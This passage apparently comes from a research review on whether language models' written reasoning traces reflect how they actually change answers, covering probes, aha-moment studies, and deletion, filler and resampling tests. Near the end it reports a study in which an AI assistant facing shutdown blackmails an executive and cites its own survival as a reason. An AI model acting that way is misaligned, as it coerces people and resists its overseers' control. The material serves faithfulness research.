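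Boppana and colleagues therefore also tested the timing within traces. They defined a probe shift as a 20% change in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next. They then checked whether an inflection point was more likely within ten steps after a shift than in stretches without one, and whether shifts were likewise more likely after inflection points.

For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a probe shift, which would fit a model that changes its answer first and writes about it later. But the pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, and inflection points barely predicted later probe shifts on either set of questions. For GPT-OSS, the main text reports the opposite order, with inflection points tending to come before shifts. But in the appendix, a reconsideration followed 59% of GPT-OSS's probe shifts on MMLU-Redux and appeared in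 only 35% of windows without a shift, so shifts also preceded inflection points. When the researchers varied the threshold from 2% to 50% and the window from one step to a hundred, the trends changed substantially. They concluded that the test reveals no consistent order.

This design is unlikely to give a clear result. The ten-paragraph window is so long that, at GPT-OSS's average rate of 0.064 reconsiderations per step, about half of all windows would contain at least one by chance. A rise from 60% to 85% on B also counts as a probe shift, even though the answer stays the same. A better test for overturned verdicts would keep only the steps where the leading option changes for good, and look for reconsiderations within one or two steps either side.

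Boppana and colleagues report one example where text and probe change together. The question is what `print tuple[0]` outputs in Python 3, for a tuple that begins with the string 'abcd'. The line is an error, because Python 3 requires parentheses after `print`. The probe leaned towards B at the start, which is the answer under Python 2's rules, and reached 90% for B after the trace had gone through the options. At step 38 the trace turned to the difference between the two versions. The answer in the text changed, and the probe moved sharply to C at about the same point.

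This is what a real revision should look like, and B had led for long enough to pass any reasonable persistence rule. But the probe's input also reflects the sentences about Python 3, and the probe may have learned that traces where the model starts to correct itself this way tend to end on another option. It would then shift at step 38 whatever had caused the change. Forcing the model to answer at steps 37 and 38 would help test this, ideally with the new sentence added a few words at a time. The researchers also chose this trace as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

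### Answers that reverse without any text

A model can abandon an answer without writing anything. Cui and Ye studied Huginn-0125, a latent reasoning model with 3.5 billion parameters. It passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly before answering, without writing a trace. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so its final layers can turn the state after any pass into an answer. Each reading is exactly what the model would have answered if it had stopped there, which removes much of the worry about misreading the state.

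Cui and Ye gave the model 260 four-option questions, each with the options in 25 different orders, and read off its answer after each of 30 passes. Asked what starfish are, given that they aren't fish, the model first settled on "fish" and then moved to "echinoderm". By the three-readings rule, 32% of instances contained a reversal.

In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The second closest accounted for 22% and the least similar for 6%. Cui and Ye compare the 72% with a chance level of 25%, but these shares add up to 100% over three wrong options, so a third seems the fairer comparison, and 72% is still well above that. The shares also include no reversals that abandoned the correct answer, even though the new answer was correct in only 52% of cases. Either the other 48% all went from one wrong answer to another, or the breakdown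 leaves some reversals out.

In one small model with an unusual design, an answer can start as a superficial match and then change through further computation alone. That result doesn't establish how ordinary reasoning models work. In the planets example, Mercury is a superficial match, so the sentence about spin might report a correction that the model has already made internally.

### Reading the premise as well as the answer

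The curve for the answer shows when D became the leading answer, but not why. An investigator can also measure, at every step, the belief on which the answer is supposed to depend. For the planets question, the investigator would cut the trace at each step and ask the model whether the length of a day depends on a planet's orbit or its spin. If the model changed its answer for the stated reason, its response to that question should change no later than the answer does.

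Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, measured a pair of curves like this. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B play 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. The opponent followed one of five fixed strategies, which the model had to work out from the history of play. After every sentence of the trace, they forced the model to name the opponent's strategy and its own next move.

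The belief about the opponent usually settled first. It reached its final value at a median of 29% of the way through the trace against an opponent that always defected, and 88% against "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move. The choice of move settled at 98%. In a regression, changes in the belief curve predicted later changes in the action curve better than the reverse, for every opponent and at every time lag. A model that based its move on its belief would produce this order, but so would a third factor that affected the belief first and the move later.

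In one round against tit for tat, the model correctly identified the opponent at around sentence 50 and kept that answer until sentence 67. It then returned to an old defection in the history and used it to reject the right answer. By sentence 75 the correct belief was gone, and the probability of defecting began to rise. This looks like a revision for the worse, in which the text, the belief and the action changed in a sensible order.

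Such retractions may be common. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong opponent, the right one had appeared earlier. However, the belief curve in the example had already jumped close to 100% and collapsed twice before sentence 50. Brief spikes like these would inflate the count unless it applied a persistence rule, which the paper doesn't mention.

Okcu and colleagues found a much looser link between beliefs and actions. They had gpt-oss-20b collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a grid. For 1,276 decisions, they made it choose a direction at up to 80 points in the trace. For 46 of these decisions, they also had it report six facts about its surroundings, such as whether there was a wall on its left. The preferred direction changed 682 times, but any of the six reports became right or wrong at the same time in only 14 of those cases (2.1%). All six reports remained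 correct in 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a worse one.

The model may still have had a reason to change direction. A longer look at the route could make a different move seem better without changing the model's beliefs about the nearest walls. The second reading is informative only if it targets the specific premise cited in the trace.

Okcu and colleagues averaged the activations for each sentence and grouped them by similarity into twelve clusters. Four clusters were more common than expected at sentences where the model's preferred move changed, by factors of 1.33 to 1.65. The same four were more common than expected both when the model switched from a worse move to a good one (1.35 to 1.77) and when it did the reverse (1.26 to 2.07). These clusters may therefore help an investigator locate a change, but they don't show whether it was an improvement, let alone whether the stated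 reason caused it.

### What the order of events can show

Suppose that in another trace, D becomes the leading decoded answer one sentence before any mention of spin. This timing doesn't favour either genuine revision or a decision followed by an invented reason, because both predict that the answer will change internally shortly before the text explains why. Even a genuine revision begins inside the model, since every token comes from activations that already exist when the token appears.

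The readouts may also exaggerate how far ahead of its written reasoning the model settles on an answer. Forcing the model to answer early can make it complete a half-formed thought, and a probe trained on final answers can predict a revision before the model makes it.

A long lead is more interesting, but its length depends on which sentence researchers measure it from. Okcu and colleagues found that the preferred move settled before the text committed to it in 99.87% of the 753 decisions where they could date both, with a median lead of 523 tokens. They counted the text as committed only at a concluding sentence that named the move, with no later sentence mentioning a different one, so a passing remark about another direction could postpone the commitment. When they measured instead from the first mention of any direction as a possible move, only 37.0% of decisions had settled beforehand.

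Zhang and colleagues' results need similar care. They had Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, answer questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, using a fixed format with the verdict at the end. On average, the model's preference became stable 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict. But reasons normally come before a conclusion, so the preference may have settled because of them. The researchers say they don't claim to show that written reasoning is unfaithful.

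A charge of rationalization depends on how early the new answer takes the lead relative to the trace's first statement of the reason. In the table of invented readings, the trace first mentions spin at step 7, and D takes the lead for good at step 8. This order fits a genuine revision, even though D leads two steps before the trace announces it. If D had led from step 2 onward, the investigator would have to explain why it led five steps before the stated reason. The stray tag could have caused this, but so could silent reasoning about spin that the model wrote down late.

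Even if the answer changes just as the trace mentions spin, the tag could still be the cause if it took effect only then. Readings taken only at the ends of sentences also can't show whether the change or the mention came first within a sentence.

The text of a trace can still change an answer that settled early. Okcu and colleagues took the prompt from one decision and attached part of a trace from another that had ended in a different move. The model then gave the move from the borrowed trace an average probability of 60% to 67%, and the move that belonged to the prompt only 13% to 17%. They also added a sentence to the model's own traces, expressing doubt and declaring the second-favourite move correct. This changed the forced answer in every case where the eventual move had a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where it had at least 95%. A neutral sentence of similar form changed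 it in only 9.6% of cases. Because the added sentence named the new move, the model may have repeated it without weighing any reason. Even so, the text affected the answer, which a flat curve over the last half of a trace would not have revealed.

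## What the wording of a revision shows

DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 contributed much to the belief that a phrase like "wait" marks a moment of insight. According to *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026), the report highlighted passages in which the model tries an approach that fails, writes something like "Wait... let's re-evaluate", and then finds one that works. Researchers call such a passage an "aha moment".

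The label implies that the words accompany a real change of approach and that this change produces the better answer. A few striking passages can't establish either point, because people tend to notice the ones that end in a correct answer.

### How often models change course, and whether it helps

To test the claim on a large scale, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro trained three small models with reinforcement learning and saved a copy of each, called a checkpoint, every 50 training steps. In their definition, an aha moment occurs for a question q at checkpoint k if three conditions hold:

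1. At every earlier checkpoint i, the model nearly always failed: P_i(correct | q) < δ₁.
2. At every earlier checkpoint i, its traces rarely changed course: P_i(shift | q) < δ₂.
3. At checkpoint k, traces that change course do better than traces in general: P_k(correct | q, shift) − P_k(correct | q) > δ₃.

All three thresholds default to 0.125. With eight traces per question at each checkpoint, the first two conditions then mean that no earlier trace was correct or changed course.

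Only 1.79% of samples met the full definition, but we can infer little from this about overturned verdicts. The definition applies to a question at a stage of training, not to a single trace, and it excludes every question the model could already answer sometimes. If a model had sometimes answered Jupiter at earlier checkpoints, its switch from Mercury to Jupiter on the planets question could not count as an aha moment, however good its reason for switching.

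Their broader category, the reasoning shift, is more useful here. They looked for shifts in just over a million traces: 723,200 from Qwen2.5-1.5B and 160,000 each from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. All three models worked on maths problems, and Qwen2.5-1.5B also worked on cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about freeing a car from a crowded grid.

A program first searched each trace for phrases such as "wait", "hold on" or "I was wrong". If it found one, another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the trace also made a material revision, such as dropping a hypothesis or switching methods. Doubtful cases counted as no shift. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 test traces. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether a trace changed course only 70% of the time on average.

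| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, maths | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

Overall, 6.31% of traces contained a shift. That is far fewer than the traces full of "wait" in the last section would suggest, but the maths prompt capped the output at 750 tokens, which left little room for revision. The crossword prompt told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed, so not every such phrase was spontaneous. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also tested R1 itself on maths, but their figures conflict. They write that at most 0.25% of its traces contained a shift at any sampling temperature, while one of their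 tables gives 4.96%.

For the smallest model, the paper's headline result is 2.57% accuracy on traces with a shift and 16.44% on traces without one. Much of this gap comes from the mix of tasks, because about 83% of the shifted traces are Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. The maths results are better evidence. The gap there was 18 percentage points, and about 8 when the researchers compared traces on the same problem. For crosswords, the direction of the gap is unclear, because shifted traces are 10.5 points more accurate in one table and 6.2 points less accurate in another.

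Comparing traces on the same problem still leaves a selection effect, because a trace that starts well has nothing to revise. Suppose a model answers the planets question 100 times. In 60 traces it starts with spin and answers Jupiter. In the other 40 it starts with orbits. In ten of those, it identifies the confusion and changes course, reaching Jupiter in six, while the remaining 30 end on Mercury. Traces with a shift are then right 60% of the time and traces without one 67% of the time, so shifts look harmful even though they corrected six answers and made none wrong.

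Low accuracy after a shift therefore doesn't show that the model faked the shift. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro conclude that shifts are symptoms of "unstable inference behavior". Their results fit that description, but would also fit a model that revises for real reasons when it is struggling with a problem, and usually still gets the answer wrong.

### Doubt when the model is uncertain, and doubt from outside

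Revisions might help mainly when a model is unsure. To measure uncertainty, the researchers computed the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at each token,

H_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

where v runs over all possible tokens, and averaged it over the trace. A high value means that the model could easily have written something else. They then compared the most uncertain fifth of traces in each task with the rest.

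In maths, among the more certain four fifths of traces, those with a shift were 22.9 points less accurate than those without. In the uncertain fifth, the gap was only 7.4 points, and it was statistically indistinguishable from zero with controls for the problem. Shifts therefore looked less harmful in uncertain traces, but not helpful. They became more common with uncertainty in crosswords and Rush Hour, but less common in maths.

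The researchers also introduced doubt themselves. After the model answered, they queried it again with an added sentence saying that something was wrong and that it should reconsider step by step. Accuracy in maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 wrong answers corrected and 23,500 right answers changed to wrong ones. In crosswords, accuracy rose by only 0.45 points, with 5,380 answers corrected and 5,004 made wrong. According to d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, the gains were larger where the first attempt had been uncertain.

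The second query also gave the model more room to work, which may explain part of the improvement. Still, the researchers introduced the doubt themselves by adding the same sentence to right and wrong answers alike, so it didn't reflect an insight by the model. A "wait" can start a useful check even if the model hasn't noticed anything. An investigator should therefore look at what comes after the phrase.

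### What makes a revision substantive

Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, provide a more detailed way to do that. They gave eleven models 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the placement of letters spell out a word or phrase. After each step of a trace, they recorded the candidate answers, the evidence used so far, and whether that evidence supported the candidates. A passage that seemed to reconsider something counted as a substantive revision only if it met four criteria:

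1. The trace already held some answer or interpretation.
2. Something identifiable triggered the change, such as a failed check.
3. The core of the state changed, meaning the candidate, the evidence, or the fit between them.
4. The trace grounded the change explicitly in evidence from the puzzle.

One puzzle shows the letters M and A inside a large E. Gemini 3.5 Flash first tried readings like "man-in-the-moon". It then wrote "No, let us sound it out carefully", used the position of the letters to supply the word "in", and got M-A-in-E, or Maine. This step meets all four criteria. The next step begins with "Let us reconsider" but reaches Maine again by the same route, so it doesn't count, although a search for reflective phrases would have flagged both steps.

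Guo and colleagues also scored each state for the correctness of the answer, the coverage of the evidence and the fit between the two. They averaged the three scores to check whether a revision reached a better state and whether the model then kept it. Their counts for all eleven models add up to the following totals.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent reconsiderations | 19,165 | – |
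| Substantive revisions | 6,386 | 33% |
| Revisions that reached a better state | 3,848 | 60% |
| Better states that the model adopted | 2,413 | 63% |

About one apparent reconsideration in eight thus ended in an improvement that the model kept. The totals are weighted towards the models that write the most, and individual models vary widely. GPT-5.5 adopted 92% of the better states it reached, while Doubao 2.1 Pro adopted only 40%, dropping 653 of 1,084. So even when the trace contains a good argument for Jupiter, the model may not have adopted it. The reader has to check that later steps still rely on it.

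These improvements seldom changed a wrong answer into a right one. Guo and colleagues could compare a trace's first preferred answer with its final answer in 2,304 cases. Of the 1,560 answers that started out wrong, the models corrected 115 (7%). Of the 744 that started out right, 33 (4%) ended up wrong. In 103 of the 115 corrections, the trace contained an adopted revision that made the answer right. But adopted improvements were also common in failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash started and finished wrong on 250 puzzles, and 171 of those traces contained at least one adopted improvement, either a better clue or a better fit with the clues.

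The criteria identify effective revisions more accurately than reflective phrases alone. In 110 traces, human reviewers had confirmed 62 effective revisions. Searching for reflective phrases found 48 of them but also raised 37 false alarms, while the full state scoring found 49 with 11 false alarms. Removing the score for evidence cut this to 36 found, with 17 false alarms. Removing the score for the answer worsened the results much less. In this small sample, how a passage used the evidence was a better indicator of an effective revision than whether the answer changed.

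Two features of the set-up limit how far these results apply to reasoning traces. Guo and colleagues switched off built-in thinking for at least four of the models, so they analysed explanations that those models wrote on request. Language models also did much of the labelling. When two of them labelled the same 50 traces, they agreed well on whether a trace contained a substantive revision, but less well on exactly where it occurred.

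Guo and colleagues also cut traces off right after the model noted a conflict and let two Qwen models continue, either with their earlier reasoning or with only a neutral summary of the evidence and the conflict. Qwen 3.7 Plus ended on the same wrong candidate in 34 of 60 cases with its earlier reasoning and in 15 without it, although correct answers rose only from 6 to 11. Qwen 3.8 Max showed the same pattern. The two conditions also differ in prompt length, but the result suggests that an answer already argued for in the text is hard to abandon, even after the model has noted a problem with it.

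### How a strong first belief affects the text

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* examines a similar pull that exists before the model writes anything. The researchers asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions directly, and took the probability of each option as the model's prior belief. They measured the strength of that belief by its entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

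H = −(1 / log n) Σ_i P(A_i | Q) log P(A_i | Q)

Here n is the number of options, and P(A_i | Q) is the probability of option i given the question. A low H means a strong belief. If a model put 85% on Mercury and 5% on each of the other three planets, H would be 0.42. Probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would give an H of 0.92.

The main analysis covers Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. When its prior belief was strong, the model wrote shorter reasoning that was more likely to support its original answer. It also spent more of that reasoning explaining the favoured answer, gave fewer reasons for rejecting the others, and was less likely to rule options out explicitly than when its belief was weak.

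Prior belief also affected how the model used its written reasoning. The relevance and explicitness of the reasoning were closely related to how much it informed the final answer when the belief was weak, but less so when the belief was strong.

In the clearest test, researchers gave one model another model's reasoning. They used only questions where the reasoning pointed to a different answer from the one the reader model favoured, and only reasoning with enough information to settle the question. They ran the test in both directions between Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B, on two sets of questions.

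| Questions and reader model | Strong prior belief | Middling | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense, OLMo2-7B | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| Common sense, Mistral-7B | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| Social situations, OLMo2-7B | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| Social situations, Mistral-7B | 38% | 57% | 70% |

The percentages show how often the reader model gave the answer that the reasoning supported. When that answer conflicted with a strong prior belief, the model gave it only about half the time or less, even when the reasoning was sufficient.

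The study used small models without special training in reasoning and didn't look at traces that change direction partway. Most of its results are correlations, and an easy question can produce both a strong belief and a short explanation without either causing the other. Still, the results give a reason to read the argument for a new answer in light of how firmly the model held the old one. A model that gave Mercury and Jupiter similar probabilities could switch to Jupiter for a minor reason. If forced answers had put Mercury at 85% for several steps, a sentence with no new fact would be a poor explanation for the switch, and the investigator should look harder for another one.

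### Four questions for reading a revision

An investigator can turn this into a short reading procedure, applied to the passage where the trace changes its answer:

1. What did the trace hold before, and for what reason?
2. What new fact or failed check prompted the change?
3. Does the new answer follow from what the trace now says?
4. Did the trace answer its old reasons, or only stop mentioning them?

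The first three questions adapt the *AhaPro* criteria. The fourth matters because a model that has only switched which answer it defends can argue as one-sidedly for the new answer as it did for the old one.

Here are two invented endings for the planets trace. The first is grounded:

> Mercury goes round the Sun in 88 days, so its day should be the shortest. Wait, 88 days is its year. A day is one spin, and Mercury takes about 59 days to spin once. Earth and Mars take about 24 hours, and Jupiter takes about ten. The answer is D.

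The second is empty:

> Mercury goes round the Sun in 88 days, so its day should be the shortest. Wait, let me think about this more carefully. I should weigh every option before I decide. Jupiter is the largest planet and stands out from the rest. On reflection, Jupiter fits the question better. The answer is D.

| Question | Grounded revision | Empty revision |
|---|---|---|
| What did the trace hold before? | Mercury, because of its 88-day orbit | The same |
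| What prompted the change? | The orbit gives the length of a year, not a day | Nothing specific; it only announces more care |
| Does D follow? | Yes, ten hours is the shortest spin listed | No, size doesn't determine the length of a day |
| Did it answer the old reason? | Yes, it explains why the 88 days don't count | No, it never returns to the 88 days |

Both endings contain "wait" and reach the right answer, so searching for reflective phrases or checking against an answer key could not distinguish them. Because readers often disagree about such passages, two people should answer the questions independently, without knowing whether the model's final answer is correct. They should also quote the words that support each of their answers, to show where they disagree.

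### What a careful reading can miss

The grounded ending would pass all four questions even if the stray tag had determined the answer D and the argument had played no part in the choice. Models can also write a fluent defence of a decision that researchers imposed by altering the models' activations. A good argument shows that the model could produce a reason for D, but not that it needed that reason to choose D.

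The empty ending can mislead in the opposite direction, because the model may have switched for a good reason that it never wrote down.

A genuine revision can also fail the third question because its reasoning is bad, as in the "shortest year" version of the example. It therefore helps to record whether the trace gives a specific reason separately from whether that reason is good, since only the first matters for deciding what to test.

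Asking the model afterwards why it changed its answer is unlikely to show whether the revision was real or a rationalization. Hao et al. (2026) inserted reasoning that influenced models' answers and then asked the models to explain the change. With extreme hints, more than 90% of the explanations did not disclose the inserted reasoning.

Reading a revision can show an investigator exactly what to test in an experiment. In the grounded ending, that is the statement that 88 days is Mercury's year, together with the spin times that follow. The empty ending has hardly anything to delete except the remark about Jupiter's size, so the investigator should look sooner for a cause in the prompt.

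## Testing whether the written reasoning changed the answer

To test whether the point about spin changed the model's answer from Mercury to Jupiter, an investigator can edit that part of the trace, rerun the model, and see whether the answer changes. This experiment is cleaner with a model than with a person because the model keeps no memory of its first run. It recomputes its activations from the prompt and whatever text the investigator leaves in place. Deleting text therefore removes any decision that depended only on that text, but a decision that came from the prompt will form again.

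Several of these edits go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023), which later researchers cite for cutting traces short, changing the numbers in them and inserting handwritten text. Early studies mostly tested whether a trace as a whole affected the answer, but when a model has abandoned an early answer, the investigator has to test one passage.

### Stopping before the revision

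The simplest test is to compare the forced answers just before and just after the revising step. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* defines the commitment boundary as the step with the largest rise in confidence, and a trace cut there already produces the final answer. The boundary's position depended mostly on the model. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

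They then altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on hard maths problems, raising or lowering each by at most five. With 20% of the numbers altered, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs if the changes came before the boundary and in 95% if they came after it. With half the numbers altered, these rates fell to 27% and 72%.

The comparison made it easier for the model to withstand errors in the later text, though. When the researchers altered numbers before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, so the model couldn't recover. When they altered later numbers, they left a complete argument in place. The model still changed its answer in 28% of runs when half the later numbers were wrong, so the later text affected the answer even though it wasn't needed to reach it.

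In some of these traces, the model abandoned answers to which it had assigned an average probability of 69%. When gpt-oss-20b solved the same maths problem several times, it mostly abandoned the same answers. For a typical pair of traces, 71% of the answers abandoned in either trace were abandoned in both. An investigator can therefore often produce more traces with the same early mistake and test the revision on those too.

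Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning can miss a step that affects the final answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) found this in *Thought Anchors* when they asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In sentence 13 the model decided to convert the number to decimal, and continuations from there reached 19 far more often. Forced answers didn't show this increase, presumably because the model had planned the conversion but not yet done it.

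The model had calculated 19 by sentence 41 and then identified the conflict with 20. The explanation that leading zeros don't count came only in sentence 66. Because the model had already reached 19 another way, deleting sentence 66 would probably leave the answer at 19. That sentence reads like the reason for the revision, so an investigator who saw no change might wrongly call the revision a rationalization.

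### Deleting the revising step

In the planets trace, the revision begins at step 7 with "Wait, a day depends on spin". Deleting only that sentence leaves the spin times in steps 8 and 9 and the conclusion in step 10, so the model can still read off D. The investigator therefore has to delete every sentence that states the reason or depends on it.

Deleting all of that and forcing an answer would be the same as stopping before the revision. Deletion tests something more only if the model continues writing from the gap, and then it may well repeat the point about spin. The gap can also leave the trace short or incoherent, which may itself change the answer.

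### Replacing it with filler

Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length shows how much of an effect comes from disrupting the trace. In *Why2Speak*, Qwen3-8B read group conversations and decided at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Cutting its reasoning in half changed 27.7% of its decisions. Replacing the reasoning with filler changed 40.3%, although the filler gave no reason for or against speaking. The flip rate, which is the share of decisions that change after an edit, therefore partly measures disruption.

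Nearly all the changes were towards speaking. Without any reasoning, the same model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, so disrupting its reasoning seems to have pushed it back to its default. This is a particular problem for overturned verdicts, because the early verdict may be the default. If a model answers Mercury whenever it doesn't reason, any edit that damages the trace enough could make it answer Mercury again, whether or not the edit removed the real reason for D.

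The researchers took the 12.6-point difference between the two rates as the effect of the reasoning's content. Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference (p = 7 × 10⁻⁸). But they say in one place that the filler replaced the removed half of the reasoning and in another that it replaced all of the reasoning. Subtracting the rates makes sense only if the filler replaced all of it, because then the two conditions differ in whether the model still has the first half of its real reasoning.

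They also tried rewarding the model during training when its decision was correct and would have changed if its reasoning had been cut. After three such training runs, the filler-adjusted difference was between 6.3 and 11.0 points, no higher than before training. The researchers suggest that a model can earn this reward by depending on the presence of some reasoning, regardless of its content.

For a single trace, the investigator can replace an unrelated sentence of similar length with the same filler. If that also restores B, the disruption is enough to explain the change.

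### Altering its content

A sentence with a changed fact usually disrupts a trace less than filler does. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, use such changes to calculate a True-Thinking Score for each step:

1. Record the answer y\* that the model gives after its full trace.
2. Cut the trace after the step s, add the words "The final result is", and measure the probability of y\*.
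3. Move the numbers in s up or down by one to three, which gives an altered step s′, and measure again. If s has no numbers, delete it instead.
4. Alter the numbers in all the earlier steps too, and repeat both measurements.

With C for the original earlier steps and C′ for the altered ones, this gives two differences, whose sizes the score averages:

N = P(y\* | C, s) − P(y\* | C, s′)

S = P(y\* | C′, s) − P(y\* | C′, s′)

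TTS = (|N| + |S|) / 2

N measures whether the model needs the step when the earlier reasoning is intact, and S measures whether the step can support the answer when the earlier reasoning has been altered. Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of Jupiter from 93% to 90% with the earlier steps intact, but from 70% to 15% when they are altered too. N is then 0.03, S is 0.55 and the score is 0.29. A test of necessity alone would have missed this step's effect because the earlier text also supported the answer.

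The researchers report results for eleven open models, with 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters. Most steps scored very low. On competition maths problems from AIME, the average score for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. On MATH, a broader set of problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Zhao and colleagues call these steps decorative. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps left its accuracy mostly intact, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly lowered it, so the score captures something about which steps the model uses.

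Some decorative steps look like self-checks. In one trace, a model calculated the side of an octagon as 4.14 inches, wrote "Wait, but let me compute", and got 4.14 again with a more careful calculation. Every step of the check scored below 0.005. The model may still have taken the check into account, because confirming an answer can leave both the answer and the model's confidence in it unchanged.

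Other cases are stronger evidence that models can ignore their own checks. Zhao and colleagues altered the earlier steps but left a correct self-check in place, and in some traces the model still followed the altered numbers to a wrong answer. By adding a vector to the activations for the check, they got the model to answer correctly in up to about 51% of these cases. They selected the cases because the model had ignored the check, so the figure doesn't measure how often models ignore correct checks.

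The score can also miss a decisive step because the alterations are small. In "Jupiter spins once in about ten hours", the number could change to anything from 7 to 13, and Jupiter would still have the shortest day. The step would score close to zero even if the answer depended on it entirely. A useful edit has to change what follows from the sentence, for example by replacing ten hours with 30.

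For common-sense questions, the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the step. In their example, a sentence about bookstores selling books and periodicals becomes one about train stations, another answer option. If the model then picks the train station, it may only be repeating the option it just read. In the planets case, an altered step should therefore avoid naming Mercury, Earth or Mars where possible.

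Such scores also fail when the model is almost certain of a one-word decision. In *Why2Speak*, the probability of the decision stayed near one whether the reasoning was present, absent or corrupted, so every step appeared to contribute nothing.

### Resampling the step

All these edits test one version of the trace, but the model could have continued in many other ways. Bogdan and colleagues therefore compared two sets of 100 continuations for each sentence S. In one set they kept S, and in the other they cut the trace just before it and let the model write something else, T. They then dropped the continuations in which T meant much the same as S, and compared the final answers A:

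importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A | T instead of S) ‖ p(A | S) ]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is zero if the answers have the same distribution in both sets and grows as the distributions become more different. It doesn't show which answers became more or less common, so for an overturned verdict the change in the share of D is easier to interpret.

In one study, researchers tested 20 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten maths problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked, influenced the final answer more than calculations or recalled facts did. When the researchers instead made the model answer partway through its reasoning, calculations shifted the answer most.

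This finding does not necessarily contradict the low scores for self-checks, because the studies measure different things. The True-Thinking Score measures the answer immediately after a step, so it could miss the effect of a sentence like "wait, let me convert this", which may matter only because of what the model writes next. Bogdan and colleagues also left out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations agreed, which is where many redundant checks would fall.

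Resampling also keeps researchers from mistaking a stated conclusion for a cause of the answer. In *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants. After writing "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the applicant 99% of the time, but the sentence had very little effect on the decision because the earlier reasoning had already determined it.

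### Why a single hand edit can mislead

Macar and colleagues also compared replacement sentences from different sources. In their main scenario, an AI assistant at a fictional company learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, and some models threaten to expose him. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage the threat, such as doubts or ethical objections. They wrote some by hand and took others from another model or from the same model's other traces. For comparison, they had the model write new sentences at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning.

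Inserting sentences from elsewhere had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. A model's own sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Models often ignored the sentences from elsewhere or quickly overrode them. In the text immediately around the insertion, 24.5% to 27.6% of the sentences from elsewhere had no visible effect, compared with 11.4% of the model's own.

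A sentence the model writes for the specific case may also make a more relevant argument, which would explain part of its advantage. The difference in immediate changes of plan was small too, at 67.4% for the model's own sentences and 62.0% to 64.7% for the others. Still, if an investigator writes "Wait, a day depends on the orbit after all" into the planets trace and the model answers D anyway, that shows little, because the model may have ignored the sentence. It would be better to have the model write many alternatives to step 7 and continue from those that don't mention spin.

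Even then, the model may bring up spin again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until a removed idea stayed out of the trace. They call the number of attempts the idea's resilience, and measure the idea's importance from continuations in which it never reappears.

They used this method to test whether self-preservation, a reason models gave for blackmail, affected the decision. Across four models, statements like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" took about one to four attempts to remove. Removing them barely changed the final decision, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect, though some of them come close to stating the decision.

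A model can state a reason that has almost no effect on what it does. Macar and colleagues describe their result as a null finding and don't claim it settles whether self-preservation plays a role. The emails about the shutdown were still in the prompt and could have influenced the model even if it never mentioned self-preservation in its reasoning.

### A worked case

Suppose an investigator runs the planets trace 100 times from each of the following starting points. The numbers are invented, and the margins are 95% margins of error:

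margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of runs that end in D and n is the number of runs.

| What the model continues from | Runs ending in D | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| The trace up to step 6 | 34% | ±9 |
| The trace up to step 7 ("a day depends on spin") | 88% | ±6 |
| Step 7 replaced by the model's own sentence about something else | 28% | ±9 |
| The same, resampled whenever spin comes back | 9% | ±6 |
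| Step 7 replaced by filler | 30% | ±9 |
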